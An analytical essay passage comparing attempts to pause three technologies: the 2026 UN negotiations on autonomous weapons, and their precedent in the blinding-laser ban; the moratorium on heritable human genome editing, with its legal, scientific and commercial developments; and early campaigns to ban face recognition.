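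The conference began with a dispute about who could speak. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) had reported the day before that diplomats expected Russia to object to speeches by observers such as the European Union. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) confirms that the dispute disrupted the opening day.

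Once the debate started, most speakers wanted binding rules. At the halfway point, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published its count in the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Some states wanted to finish a protocol within a year, but the main proposal allowed until 2028.

The parties then bargained over the wording behind closed doors. The fullest account is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, which gives this sequence:

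| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
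| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The majority had given way on the instrument's legal status before "elaborate" replaced "negotiate". According to Løvold, Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. Russia also reportedly objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions".

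Løvold works for Lex International Fund, which campaigns for a treaty, so the account needs checking. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report, supports much of it. Reuters saw a draft on Friday that put off binding rules despite support from about 100 states, and reported that Russia repeatedly raised objections and minor amendments. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), from the Associated Press, confirms the verb "elaborate", the 2028 date and the lack of any commitment to binding rules. Only Løvold reports the changes made in the early hours.

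The United States and Russia played unequal parts in those changes. The United States opposed a mandate for binding rules, and Reuters describes American and Russian delegates huddled around the Swiss chair as the deadline approached. But Løvold's account of the last hours names only Russia as objecting to the word "negotiate". It does not establish whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock text.

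Campaigners and officials judged the result very differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) calls it "an empty agreement". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the Swiss foreign ministry welcomed "a significant step forward".

Earlier mandates help to show that the parties are making slow progress. In 2021, they told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). The 2023 mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (reproduced in United Nations, 2025). The new task is to elaborate an instrument. The parties already used the word "elaborate" five years ago, but the task has since moved from measures to elements and now to a whole text.

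The text may still have no legal force. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that the parties left that question to a recommendation by the experts, who also work by consensus. Russia or the United States can therefore block a binding protocol in the expert group and again when the parties meet to adopt it. They could also have blocked one under a mandate to negotiate, so the majority lost less in the last hours than the campaigners' anger suggests.

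### What armies fielded in the meantime

The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that countries are already using weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. This is well established for air defences like Phalanx and anti-radar weapons like Harpy, but the evidence is much weaker for weapons that target people or vehicles.

The best-known case comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo reported that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2", made in Turkey, had hunted down retreating fighters the previous year. The panel wrote that operators had programmed the weapons to attack without a data link. It did not show that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target in Libya or killed anyone there, though many newspapers reported the first killing by an autonomous weapon. STM had advertised the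 drone's autonomous abilities, but its chief executive said after the report appeared that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button.

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Both sides have responded with onboard software that can follow a target through the last few hundred metres after the pilot has marked it. Soldiers, engineers and reporters have widely documented this software, which automates guidance but not the choice of target.

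Claims that drones in Ukraine choose targets themselves have weaker support. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone had carried out such attacks on a small scale, but nobody outside the company confirmed this. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets using an onboard computer. The service had examined captured drones, which can show what the hardware can do but not how Russian troops use it. The service also had a reason to make Russian weapons sound alarming.

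A treaty limited to weapons that select their own targets would not cover Lavender, a software system used by the Israeli army. In 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each before approving an attack. If the report is right, a person approved each target but exercised little judgment. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

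By November 2026, activists were telling the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike independently had been used in a few places but not widely deployed. The Future of Life Institute's statement of the same day that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians" goes beyond the public evidence. Reuters refers more cautiously to "AI-assisted weapons" in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

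The 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons was right about cheap mass production, since Ukraine alone now builds drones by the million, but it predicted autonomy too early. However, a drone that can recognise and follow a tank already has most of the technology it needs to select one as a target, and adding the rest may take only a software update. Governments therefore have less time to act before autonomous weapons are widely used than the small number of confirmed cases might suggest.

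### The military case against a pause

Armed forces want autonomous weapons because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a salvo of missiles, and because a drone that can find its own target still works when the enemy jams its radio. A country under invasion that gave up such weapons during a moratorium could lose soldiers and territory, and those losses might be permanent.

Supporters of a treaty can partly answer this objection by asking for less. In 2021 the ICRC recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and restricting the rest. Ships could keep their missile defences under such rules. Ukraine would probably have to give up drones that target soldiers on their own, so the objection still applies there.

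Some defenders of the technology also argue that machines could spare civilians, because a robot does not need to protect itself and can hold its fire until the target is confirmed. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has made this case for years but supported Heyns's moratorium. He opposed a ban because it would rule out weapons that might behave better than soldiers, but he thought armies should wait until someone had shown that they did. This is an option-value argument, but it depends on testing, which Heyns's moratorium would have halted.

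Russia and the United States argue that existing law already covers these weapons. The laws of war apply to any weapon, and many states are required to review new ones before using them. But states conduct these reviews themselves, mostly in private, so outsiders cannot check how strictly they apply the rules.

The hardest objection to answer is that rival states might ignore a ban. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, opposed a global ban because nobody could verify compliance and it doubted that Russia or China would comply. An inspector who examined a drone could not tell what software it would run the next day. A pause that rivals ignore also does more harm here than in most other cases, because an army that waits while its enemy deploys a better weapon may lose a war.

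Campaigners reply that this is a reason for a treaty, because no state could safely stop alone. They are right that states would need to act together, and the letters of 2015 and 2017 were aimed at that problem. But a treaty reassures a government only if that government expects its rivals to comply, and neither letter explained how anyone would check compliance.

### Why blinding lasers were easier

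The CCW's parties did once prohibit a new weapon before armies had widely deployed it. In October 1995, at their first review conference, they adopted by consensus a protocol against lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. They have failed to adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons under the same treaty.

Before blinding lasers were banned, the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes, and a Chinese state company was offering a portable one, the ZM-87, at arms fairs. The ICRC had gathered experts on the subject since 1989, and Human Rights Watch publicised the American programmes in 1995. That September the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind permanently, and it soon cancelled the rifle-mounted weapon. China, Russia and the United States later joined the protocol banning blinding lasers. Since then, nobody has documented an army using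 a purpose-built blinding laser on any significant scale.

Early action cannot by itself explain why governments banned blinding lasers, although that is the usual explanation. Heyns also called for a moratorium early, when few weapons of the type he feared existed. Blinding lasers were closer to deployment in 1995 than autonomous drones that target people were in 2013.

Both kinds of weapon have met public opposition, so public horror does not explain the difference either. Deliberate blinding disgusted people, and veterans' groups helped make the case against it. Polls in many countries have found majorities against autonomous weapons, and the Pope, the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross have all called for binding rules.

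It mattered more that negotiators in 1995 could define the banned weapon by the injury its designers intended. They still allowed armies to use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs and temporarily dazzle an enemy, even though these might sometimes blind people by accident. Autonomy has no single purpose of this kind, because engineers can add it to almost any weapon, and the same software may be used to defend a ship or hunt a soldier.

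States gave up blinding lasers mainly because the weapons had little military value. An army that can see an enemy soldier well enough to blind him can usually shoot him. American officers also had reason to fear a cheap weapon that could blind their own troops and pilots. Similarly, the companies that gave up sterile seeds had other ways to protect their sales. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, could give armies an advantage they cannot easily get by other means.

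The protocol has no inspections, so it also weakens the claim that nobody will observe a ban without them. It prohibits use and transfer but does not expressly forbid development or production. States can rely on such a limited agreement when cheating would gain them little, but that is much less likely to be true of autonomous weapons.

The consensus rule explains less of the failure than campaigners suggest, because it also gave every party a veto in 1995, and none valued blinding lasers enough to block the ban on them. The Future of Life Institute now wants states to take the issue of autonomous weapons to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". The UN General Assembly could open treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, but no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty.

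The 1997 landmine treaty is a more hopeful precedent. Governments negotiated it outside the CCW after consensus talks there had produced only weak limits on mines, and more than 160 states joined. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, though production and trade fell sharply and the stigma against mines influenced even some states that had not signed. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they feared Russia, which had never joined.

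## Heritable human genome editing

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo that is then used to start a pregnancy. No military is seeking it, and no government has announced a programme to develop it. Scientists have urged one another to hold off since 2015, and most countries with a policy on the subject forbid it. The only known births are those of three children in China, whose embryos the biophysicist He Jiankui edited. But in 2026 researchers reported a much cleaner way to edit embryos, and several companies now hope to offer the procedure.

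### Body cells and embryos

Editing tools change a chosen stretch of DNA. CRISPR-Cas9, which biologists adapted from a bacterial defence in 2012, cuts both strands. The cell then repairs the cut, often with a small error that disables the gene. Base editing, which David Liu of Harvard and colleagues introduced in 2016, nicks only one strand and changes one DNA letter into another.

Somatic editing changes cells in a patient's body, such as blood stem cells. The patient's children do not inherit these changes, because doctors target tissues that do not make eggs or sperm. American regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell anaemia, in 2023. Zimmer (2026), in the *New York Times*, describes a baby whom doctors cured of a potentially lethal disorder in 2025 with a customised base editor.

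An edit to an embryo can reach those tissues because every cell in the body descends from the fertilised egg. If the editor acts before the egg first divides, all the person's cells may carry the change, including those that later make eggs or sperm. If it acts later, the embryo may become a mosaic, in which only some cells carry the edit.

Scientists also edit embryos purely for research. British and American law lets them do so if they destroy the embryos within 14 days. Nobody inherits these edits, and most calls for restraint do not cover this research.

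### The statements of 2015

Two groups of scientists published appeals in March 2015, about a week apart. In *Nature*, Edward Lanphier, who ran the gene-editing company Sangamo, and four colleagues asked scientists not to edit human embryos even in the laboratory. One of their worries was that public anger would spread to somatic treatments, which Sangamo was developing. In *Science*, David Baltimore, Paul Berg and sixteen others asked only that nobody use gene editing to make babies while society discussed it. Baltimore and Berg had signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA.

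That December, the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington. The organisers concluded that clinical use would be "irresponsible" until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* describes this as a temporary prohibition, though the organisers avoided the word "moratorium". One of their six concerns was that altered genes would be hard to remove from the population and would not stay in one country. The others were editing errors, unforeseen effects, duties to future generations, inequality, and the morality of deliberately steering human evolution.

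The consensus loosened in February 2017, when the US academies said that trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict conditions. Baylis (2017), in *Human Germline Genome Editing*, asked how the academies had moved the practice from "irresponsible" to "permissible" in fourteen months. But *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review of ethics statements from around the world, found that most opposed heritable editing for the time being and that some favoured a moratorium.

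### He Jiankui

In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos. Their father had HIV. He Jiankui had used Cas9 to try to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. A third edited child was born the following year.

The medical case for the edits was poor because clinics could already wash sperm to keep a father from passing on HIV. The edits also did not reproduce the natural CCR5 variant that protects some people, and one twin seems to have kept a working copy of the gene. He Jiankui described all three children as healthy in a January 2026 interview, but Zimmer notes that nobody has independently evaluated them.

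A 2003 rule from China's health ministry already forbade clinics to use edited embryos, but it carried no serious penalty. A news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns against heritable editing, describes the law then in force as "ill defined". In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui of "illegal medical practice" under a broader statute, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. It also convicted two colleagues.

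Baltimore called the affair "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". NASW's *Heritable consequences* objects that nobody had explicitly drawn the line He Jiankui crossed. This objection is too generous, given the 2003 rule and the summit statement. But the summit organisers had not named anyone to decide when their conditions were met, so a scientist who wanted to proceed could make that decision alone.

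### The calls for a moratorium

In March 2019 the geneticist Eric Lander and seventeen colleagues called in *Nature* for a moratorium, a word the summit organisers had avoided. They asked governments to pledge publicly not to allow any clinical use of heritable genome editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could set its own policy if it gave notice, consulted internationally, assessed the case openly and had broad agreement among its own people. The pledges would be voluntary and would not cover laboratory research. The signatories included Berg, Liu and the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang.

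Jennifer Doudna, another CRISPR pioneer, declined to sign. She preferred strict regulation because she thought a moratorium would last indefinitely and offer no route to responsible use. Baltimore feared that the word "moratorium" would lead people to think of the rule as rigid while the science was still changing. Lander's proposal did include a time limit and a route forward, so Doudna's objection does not apply to it as written. The history of moratoria gives her objection more support, since the pause on commercial whaling also had conditions for ending and is still in force.

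No government adopted the proposal, but the organisers of a third summit, in London in 2023, still called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time". In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represent the makers and researchers of cell and gene therapies, asked for a ten-year moratorium.

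| Call | Request | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Lanphier and colleagues, March 2015 | No editing of human embryos, even for research | Open-ended |
| Baltimore and colleagues, March 2015 | No clinical use | While society discusses it |
| Summit organisers, December 2015 | No clinical use | Until it is safe and society broadly agrees |
| Lander and colleagues, March 2019 | Pledges by governments to allow no clinical use | About five years, then national decisions |
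| Three cell and gene therapy bodies, May 2025 | No clinical use | Ten years |

In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) repeated the call last August. They give three reasons: a lack of medical need, unproven safety, and unresolved questions of ethics and governance. They raise permanence only as part of the safety concern, because an unintended change could affect later generations. Hunt leads the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, whose members sell or develop somatic treatments. A pause on embryo editing costs those companies little and protects them from a scandal that could turn the public against their products, much as Lanphier had feared in 2015.

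### What the law forbids

None of these calls is legally binding. In the United States, Congress blocks trials of heritable editing through a budget rider, a provision it first attached to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) funding in December 2015. Anyone who wants to test a new treatment on people must apply to the FDA, and the trial may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless it objects. The rider forbids the FDA from spending money to acknowledge any application that involves an embryo with a heritable genetic change. Such an application is treated as never received, so the 30-day period never starts.

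The agency therefore cannot approve a trial, however good the evidence. The rider is formally a short moratorium because it expires with the budget it belongs to, but Congress has kept renewing it for more than a decade. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, and the full committee restored it within weeks. The rider does not restrict privately funded laboratory research.

The main treaty is the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997. It allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to alter descendants' genomes. Germany and Britain never joined but have their own prohibitions. After the He Jiankui case, China made implanting an edited human embryo a crime, effective March 2021, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. Official Chinese guidelines issued in 2024 also rule out clinical use.

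Françoise Baylis and three colleagues counted such rules in 2020. One of the four, writing in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, gives these results for the 106 countries they surveyed:

| Policy | Editing to start a pregnancy | Editing in the laboratory only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
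| Permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear | 3 | 6 |
| No relevant policy | 28 | 66 |

Baylis and colleagues wanted to correct the impression that few rules existed, and the first column does so. But a Guardian editorial (2026) overstates the rules when it refers to "a worldwide legal prohibition". The survey left out nearly half the world's countries, 28 of those it covered had no policy on the matter, and some of the documents it counted are guidelines rather than laws.

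South Africa has come closest to allowing heritable genome editing. In 2024 its research-ethics council issued guidelines with a section on heritable editing that several scholars read as permitting it. The council withdrew that section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that a national dialogue in October 2026 began a wider consultation on what should replace it. The same month, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026), Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson argued in the medical journal *JAMA* for enforceable international rules.

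### Whether an edit can be undone

A letter on The New York Times letters page *Trump and Iran* (2026) complains that coverage of embryo editing dwells on eugenics and neglects "the potential to permanently alter human genes for generations". Whether an edit is permanent depends on whether one means the edited person, their descendants or the whole population.

The claim of irreversibility is strongest for the edited person. In *You can't retract a designer baby*, the stem-cell biologist Paul Knoepfler points out that the change would be in nearly all of the child's trillions of cells, and that nobody could reverse it in all of them. A commenter on the post replied that many genetic diseases affect only certain tissues, so doctors might need to correct only those, for example by re-editing breast and ovarian tissue if an edit accidentally raised the risk of breast cancer. Another commenter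 answered that a single missed cell can start a cancer. *Reversibility of genome editing*, from the German bioethics reference centre DRZE, concludes that somatic treatment might relieve some side effects but that the change itself is usually irreversible. Even perfect re-editing would come too late for a child whose heart or brain had already formed abnormally.

The irreversibility claim is weaker for descendants. DRZE notes that embryo testing or a second round of editing could stop a change from being passed on. Testing depends on how many copies of the gene were edited. Someone with one edited copy passes it to half their embryos on average, so with five embryos there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one is free of it. Someone with two edited copies passes one to every embryo, so testing cannot help until those children have embryos of their own. Many edited people might have two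 edited copies. In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026) injected a base editor in protein form into fertilised eggs, and 61 per cent of the embryo cells they examined had the edit in both copies of the target gene.

Re-editing might help those families. One type of base editor turns the DNA pair A–T into G–C and another does the opposite, so in principle the second can restore what the first changed. *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argued that molecular methods of reversal now undermine the traditional ethical case against heritable editing. They are right that the DNA of a family line could be corrected. But a correction would itself be heritable editing,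 with the same risk of mosaics and stray changes, and it would not help the first child.

Removing a harmful edit from the population would also require the descendants' cooperation, which no decent government would force. Lander and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that every carrier would have to agree either to have no children or to use testing.

The claim is weakest for the population as a whole. Unlike a gene drive, an ordinary edit has no built-in tendency to spread. Suppose that a person with two edited copies has two children, and that every descendant also has two children with an unrelated partner. Both children will carry the edit, as will, on average, two of the four grandchildren and two of the eight great-grandchildren. The edit persists but becomes rarer among the descendants, and it may disappear by chance. Changing the human gene pool noticeably would take very many edited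 births.

Some philosophers also doubt that lasting effects on descendants set heritable editing apart. Nutrition, schooling and the layout of cities also shape people not yet born, who cannot consent and may find the results hard to reverse. Every child inherits dozens of new mutations that arise naturally. These comparisons show that permanence alone cannot make heritable editing wrong, but not that a particular edit is safe enough to try. A doctor who causes a mutation also has to justify it, which no one has to do for a natural one.

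The same comparisons weaken the argument from consent, at least in its simplest form. No child consents to being conceived, and parents routinely choose medical treatment for babies. According to BioEdge's *Singer and Savulescu back germline editing*, Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu argued that He Jiankui's error was the risk to the children, not gene editing itself. Consent matters more after the birth. BioEdge's *NEJM debates repairing human germlines* describes the philosopher Bryan Cwik's point that a proper trial would have to monitor the edited children, their children and their grandchildren, because some effects might appear only after two or three generations. Those people could refuse to take part, which would leave the edit's effects unknown.

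Defenders of restraint have shown that the first child bears an irreversible risk, though critics have shown that this does not automatically extend to all future generations. The risk to the first child is enough to justify waiting if that child would gain little from the edit.

### The alternative of embryo screening

Most prospective parents who fear passing on a genetic disease can avoid it without editing. A clinic fertilises several eggs, tests a few cells from each embryo and transfers one that will not develop the disease. This works whenever the parents can produce such an embryo, and the laws of inheritance show how often that is:

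| Parents | Average share of embryos free of the disease |
|---|---|
| Both healthy carriers of a recessive disease, such as cystic fibrosis | 3 in 4 |
| One has a single copy of a dominant disease gene, such as Huntington's | 1 in 2 |
| Both have the same recessive disease | None |
| One has two copies of a dominant disease gene | None |

*Germline genome editing versus preimplantation genetic diagnosis* (Ranisch, 2019) confirms that in some cases only editing could give a couple a healthy child who is genetically related to both of them. The couples in the last two rows are very rare, but editing might also benefit a larger group of couples who have few embryos and would otherwise discard some of them. Nathan Treff, one of Jerabek's co-authors and the chief clinical officer of the embryo-screening company Nucleus Genomics, makes this argument.

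Fyodor Urnov of the University of California, Berkeley, who signed Lanphier's appeal in 2015, still thinks screening embryos makes far more sense than editing them. He told Zimmer that fertility clinics have a safe record going back to 1978, whereas embryo editing is something "we can never truly de-risk". His argument is persuasive for most inherited diseases, but it does not apply to couples who cannot produce a healthy embryo. Those couples can still use donated eggs or sperm, or adopt.

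### The embryo experiments of June 2026

When the scientists asked in 2015 for more research before any clinical use, nobody knew how Cas9 behaved in human embryos. Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University tested this in 2020 by trying to repair a mutation that causes blindness. The repair failed in about half the embryos. Some lost long stretches of DNA, and others lost the whole chromosome. Egli told Zimmer that the consequences were "absolutely catastrophic".

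On 1 June 2026 the same group released the study by Jerabek and colleagues, which compared Cas9 with base editing at PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and at a pair of genes for fetal haemoglobin. In cells from embryos that had received Cas9, 17 of 48 attempts to copy the target region failed, which suggests the region was broken or missing. Every attempt succeeded in the base-edited cells, and the two targeted chromosomes were intact in all 117 samples the group checked.

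When the group injected the editor as RNA, from which the embryo had to make the protein, none of 19 embryos developed beyond the first few divisions. When they injected the finished protein at the same stage, 8 of 25 did.

The method was still far from ready for a clinic. Of the nine embryos that the group could check for mosaicism at PCSK9, seven were mosaic. A clinic that tests a few cells from a mosaic embryo may see a perfect edit and miss the unedited cells. The group also found stray edits elsewhere in the genome, depending on the guide they used. The study later appeared in *Nature*. In IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026), Jerabek says the goal was basic research, not a method for modifying embryos.

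In *Nature* on 25 June, a second team showed that a human embryo needs a gene called NANOG to form the cells that become the body (Bower, Orsi and colleagues, 2026). The team used base editing to disable the gene. Monash University's *First use of precision editing to study human embryo development* stresses that using the technique to prevent inherited disease remains illegal in Britain and Australia.

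These experiments are good evidence that waiting had option value. If clinics had started in 2016 with the tool then available, many embryos would have had broken or missing chromosomes, and some of the damage might have gone unnoticed until after birth. Because the pause applied only to clinical use, researchers could keep working on embryos in the laboratory and had time to discover the problem and find a better tool. During the American funding pause on dangerous virus experiments, scientists learned much less about the risk that had prompted it.

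But laboratory work will not answer every question. Ana Iltis, a bioethicist at Wake Forest University, told Zimmer that some harmful effects might not be evident until after birth. When an edit copies a common natural variant, scientists can study people who already have it. The haemoglobin edit copies such a variant, but the PCSK9 edit is not known in nature, so scientists have no known natural carriers in whom to study its lifelong effects.

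Research also spreads knowledge that nobody can withdraw. The chemist Alexis Komor says "the cat's out of the bag" in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. Urnov complained that the Columbia group had given "baby improvers" a "how-to manual". Later that month, Knoepfler (2026) asked for a temporary moratorium on heritable editing in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*. Such a moratorium would stop births but not publications. Lanphier's broader proposal might have prevented the Columbia group from publishing its methods, but researchers would not have learned how dangerous Cas9 was.

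### The companies

Cathy Tie, a Canadian entrepreneur, launched a company called Manhattan Project in the summer of 2025. She told NPR (2025) that she wanted to end genetic disease by editing embryos "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". NPR described the company as the first to announce publicly that it planned to make gene-edited babies. It soon changed its name to Manhattan Genomics and stopped work at the end of the year after a dispute between its founders.

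In March 2026, Tie launched another company, Origin Genomics. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, a hostile but detailed account, quotes the company's plans. Origin intends to begin with mitochondrial replacement, in which a clinic puts the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg to avoid a disease of the mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy. It promises to offer this in the United States only if new legislation allows it. Tie has also said that she wants to offer "a broad range of germline gene therapies". By September, the company was testing its technology on cells in New York, according to Stein (2026), *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*.

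Tie has named state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal prohibitions. These laws let some patients take treatments the FDA has not approved. This route looks unpromising because the laws generally cover only treatments that have passed a first trial in people, and the budget rider prevents such a trial for an edited embryo. A state law also cannot override a federal one.

USC's *Build-A-Baby* reports that the San Francisco company Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Preventive says its research is still preclinical. Nucleus Genomics will pay for the next stage of Egli's research, which the federal government does not fund. That stage includes attempts to avoid mosaics and tests on embryos of about 100 cells, the size at which clinics usually freeze them. Nucleus describes itself as "a natural pathway" for bringing such technologies into clinics, though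 Treff says there is still work to do first.

He Jiankui has also returned to the field. Gizmodo's *When Will Genetically Modifying Our Children Go Mainstream* reports that he promised, after leaving prison in 2022, to obey domestic and international rules. By August 2025, he had vowed to resume work on gene-edited babies (Stein, 2025). Hank Greely, a bioethicist at Stanford, warned Stein against bringing Silicon Valley's habits to reproduction because "the things you are breaking are babies".

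None of these companies has reported starting a pregnancy. Tie still told Kleeman (2026), in *'There is no way to stop this'*, that nobody can prevent embryo editing. The record since 2019 offers little support for her claim so far.

### How far the pause has held

By the definition used here, the pause on heritable editing is durable. It has lasted eleven years, and nearly everyone able to do the work has observed it. The one known breach, by He Jiankui, produced three children, the last born in 2019. There may be other edited children, since they would look like any others and no one inspects fertility clinics for them. But a long series of secret births is unlikely, because He Jiankui sought fame and a company would want customers, and both require publicity.

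Law accounts for much of this restraint. The search for countries with looser rules suggests that the American rider is a real obstacle. In Russia, the biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos, first to prevent HIV and then deafness. He promised to wait for official approval, the health ministry called the idea premature, and no birth followed. Enforcement is fairly easy because anyone who edits an embryo needs a fertility clinic to transfer it, and the clinic could lose its licence. China's weak 2003 rule failed to stop He Jiankui, but his prison sentence probably did more to deter others.

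Law explains only part of the restraint, because 28 of the surveyed countries had no rule on heritable editing and a determined company could have gone to one of them. In those countries, the danger of editing and the lack of need for it explain more. A clinic that used Cas9 would have risked seriously harming the child, and embryo screening already gave most couples what they wanted.

Mitochondrial replacement helps separate these causes from the argument about permanence. A girl born after the procedure will pass the donor's mitochondria to her children, so the change is heritable and about as hard to reverse as an edit. Britain still legalised the procedure in 2015, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births. Regulators allow it only for women whom embryo screening is unlikely to help. Parliament accepted a permanent change when the disease was serious and there was no good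 alternative. The comparison with editing is imperfect, because mitochondria contain only 37 genes and ministers insisted that those do not shape a person's character or appearance.

The argument from irreversibility seems to have been secondary. It was one concern among six in 2015 and a minor one in the industry's latest appeal. It does not seem to have inspired the main treaty, the Oviedo Convention, either. The treaty's official commentary focuses on the fear that someone would try to produce people with chosen characteristics. Many of the legal bans also date from before 2012, when nobody could edit an embryo accurately and countries gave up nothing by banning it.

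As editing improves, safety concerns will do less to restrain its use. If researchers solve mosaicism, the pause will depend more heavily on law and on most couples being able to use screening instead. Screening can only choose among genes the parents already have, so it is a poor substitute for people who want their child to have other genes. Urnov expects these people to be the real market for editing. But most traits they might want depend on hundreds or thousands of genes, and Egli doubts that anyone could safely change more than about five in one embryo.

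## Face surveillance

Scientists first called for restraint in 2015, before anyone had edited a baby's genes, but campaigners against face recognition started long after the technology was in use. Some American police had been searching databases of faces since about 2001. The campaigners warned that the technology would soon be too embedded to remove. Between 2019 and 2021 they won bans in more than a dozen cities, a temporary halt in California and promises from three large companies. Legislators have since lifted or loosened several of these restrictions, and federal agencies are expanding their use of face recognition.

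### How a computer matches a face

Face recognition software finds a face in an image and adjusts it to a standard size and angle. A neural network turns the face into a template, a list of several hundred numbers. Engineers train the network to produce more similar templates for photographs of the same person than for photographs of different people. The software scores how similar two templates are and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more correct matches, but also more false matches between people who look alike.

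Police usually use facial recognition to compare one face with many, whereas an airport gate compares a traveller only with their passport photograph. The New York police department's policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), describes comparing a "probe image", such as a still from a shop's camera, with a gallery of arrest and parole photographs. The software returns the most similar faces, and a detective decides whether to pursue any of them.

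In live facial recognition, a camera scans everyone who walks past, and software checks each face against a watchlist. It therefore checks thousands of people who are not suspected of a crime, whereas a search of stored photographs normally starts with a crime and one unknown person.

Live scanning also makes far more comparisons. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. Searching 10 million stored photographs for one face will produce ten false matches on average. If 50,000 people walk past a camera linked to a watchlist of 10,000, the software makes 500 million comparisons and raises about 500 false alerts. Police who scan crowds therefore need a much stricter matching threshold, which makes the software miss more of the people they are looking for.

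### Hartzog and Selinger's argument

In August 2018, Hartzog, a law professor, and Selinger, a philosopher, argued in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* that face recognition would be irreversible, and called for a complete ban covering both companies and governments. The Brazilian marketing site Meio e Mensagem reprinted the whole essay in *A face do mal da Face Recognition* (2018).

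They gave five reasons for treating faces differently from fingerprints or location data:

- People cannot easily hide or change their faces, and a distant camera can capture them.
- Governments and companies already hold named photographs from driving licences, arrests and social media.
- The cameras are already in place, on streets and on police uniforms.
- Once a database exists, a few lines of code can connect it to live video.
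- A face links a person's life offline with everything they do online, including under a false name.

They made an argument from entrenchment, predicting that if development continued, "a formidable infrastructure will be built, and we'll be stuck with it." Publicised successes and fear of seeming weak on security would then extend its use.

Hartzog and Selinger wanted a ban rather than a moratorium because they did not expect further study to change the answer. They compared the ban to the landmine treaty. They also rejected the regulation that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had just proposed. Rules based on consent fail, they argued, because nobody has time to manage so many requests, and rules that permit beneficial uses still require the cameras and databases that make abuse possible.

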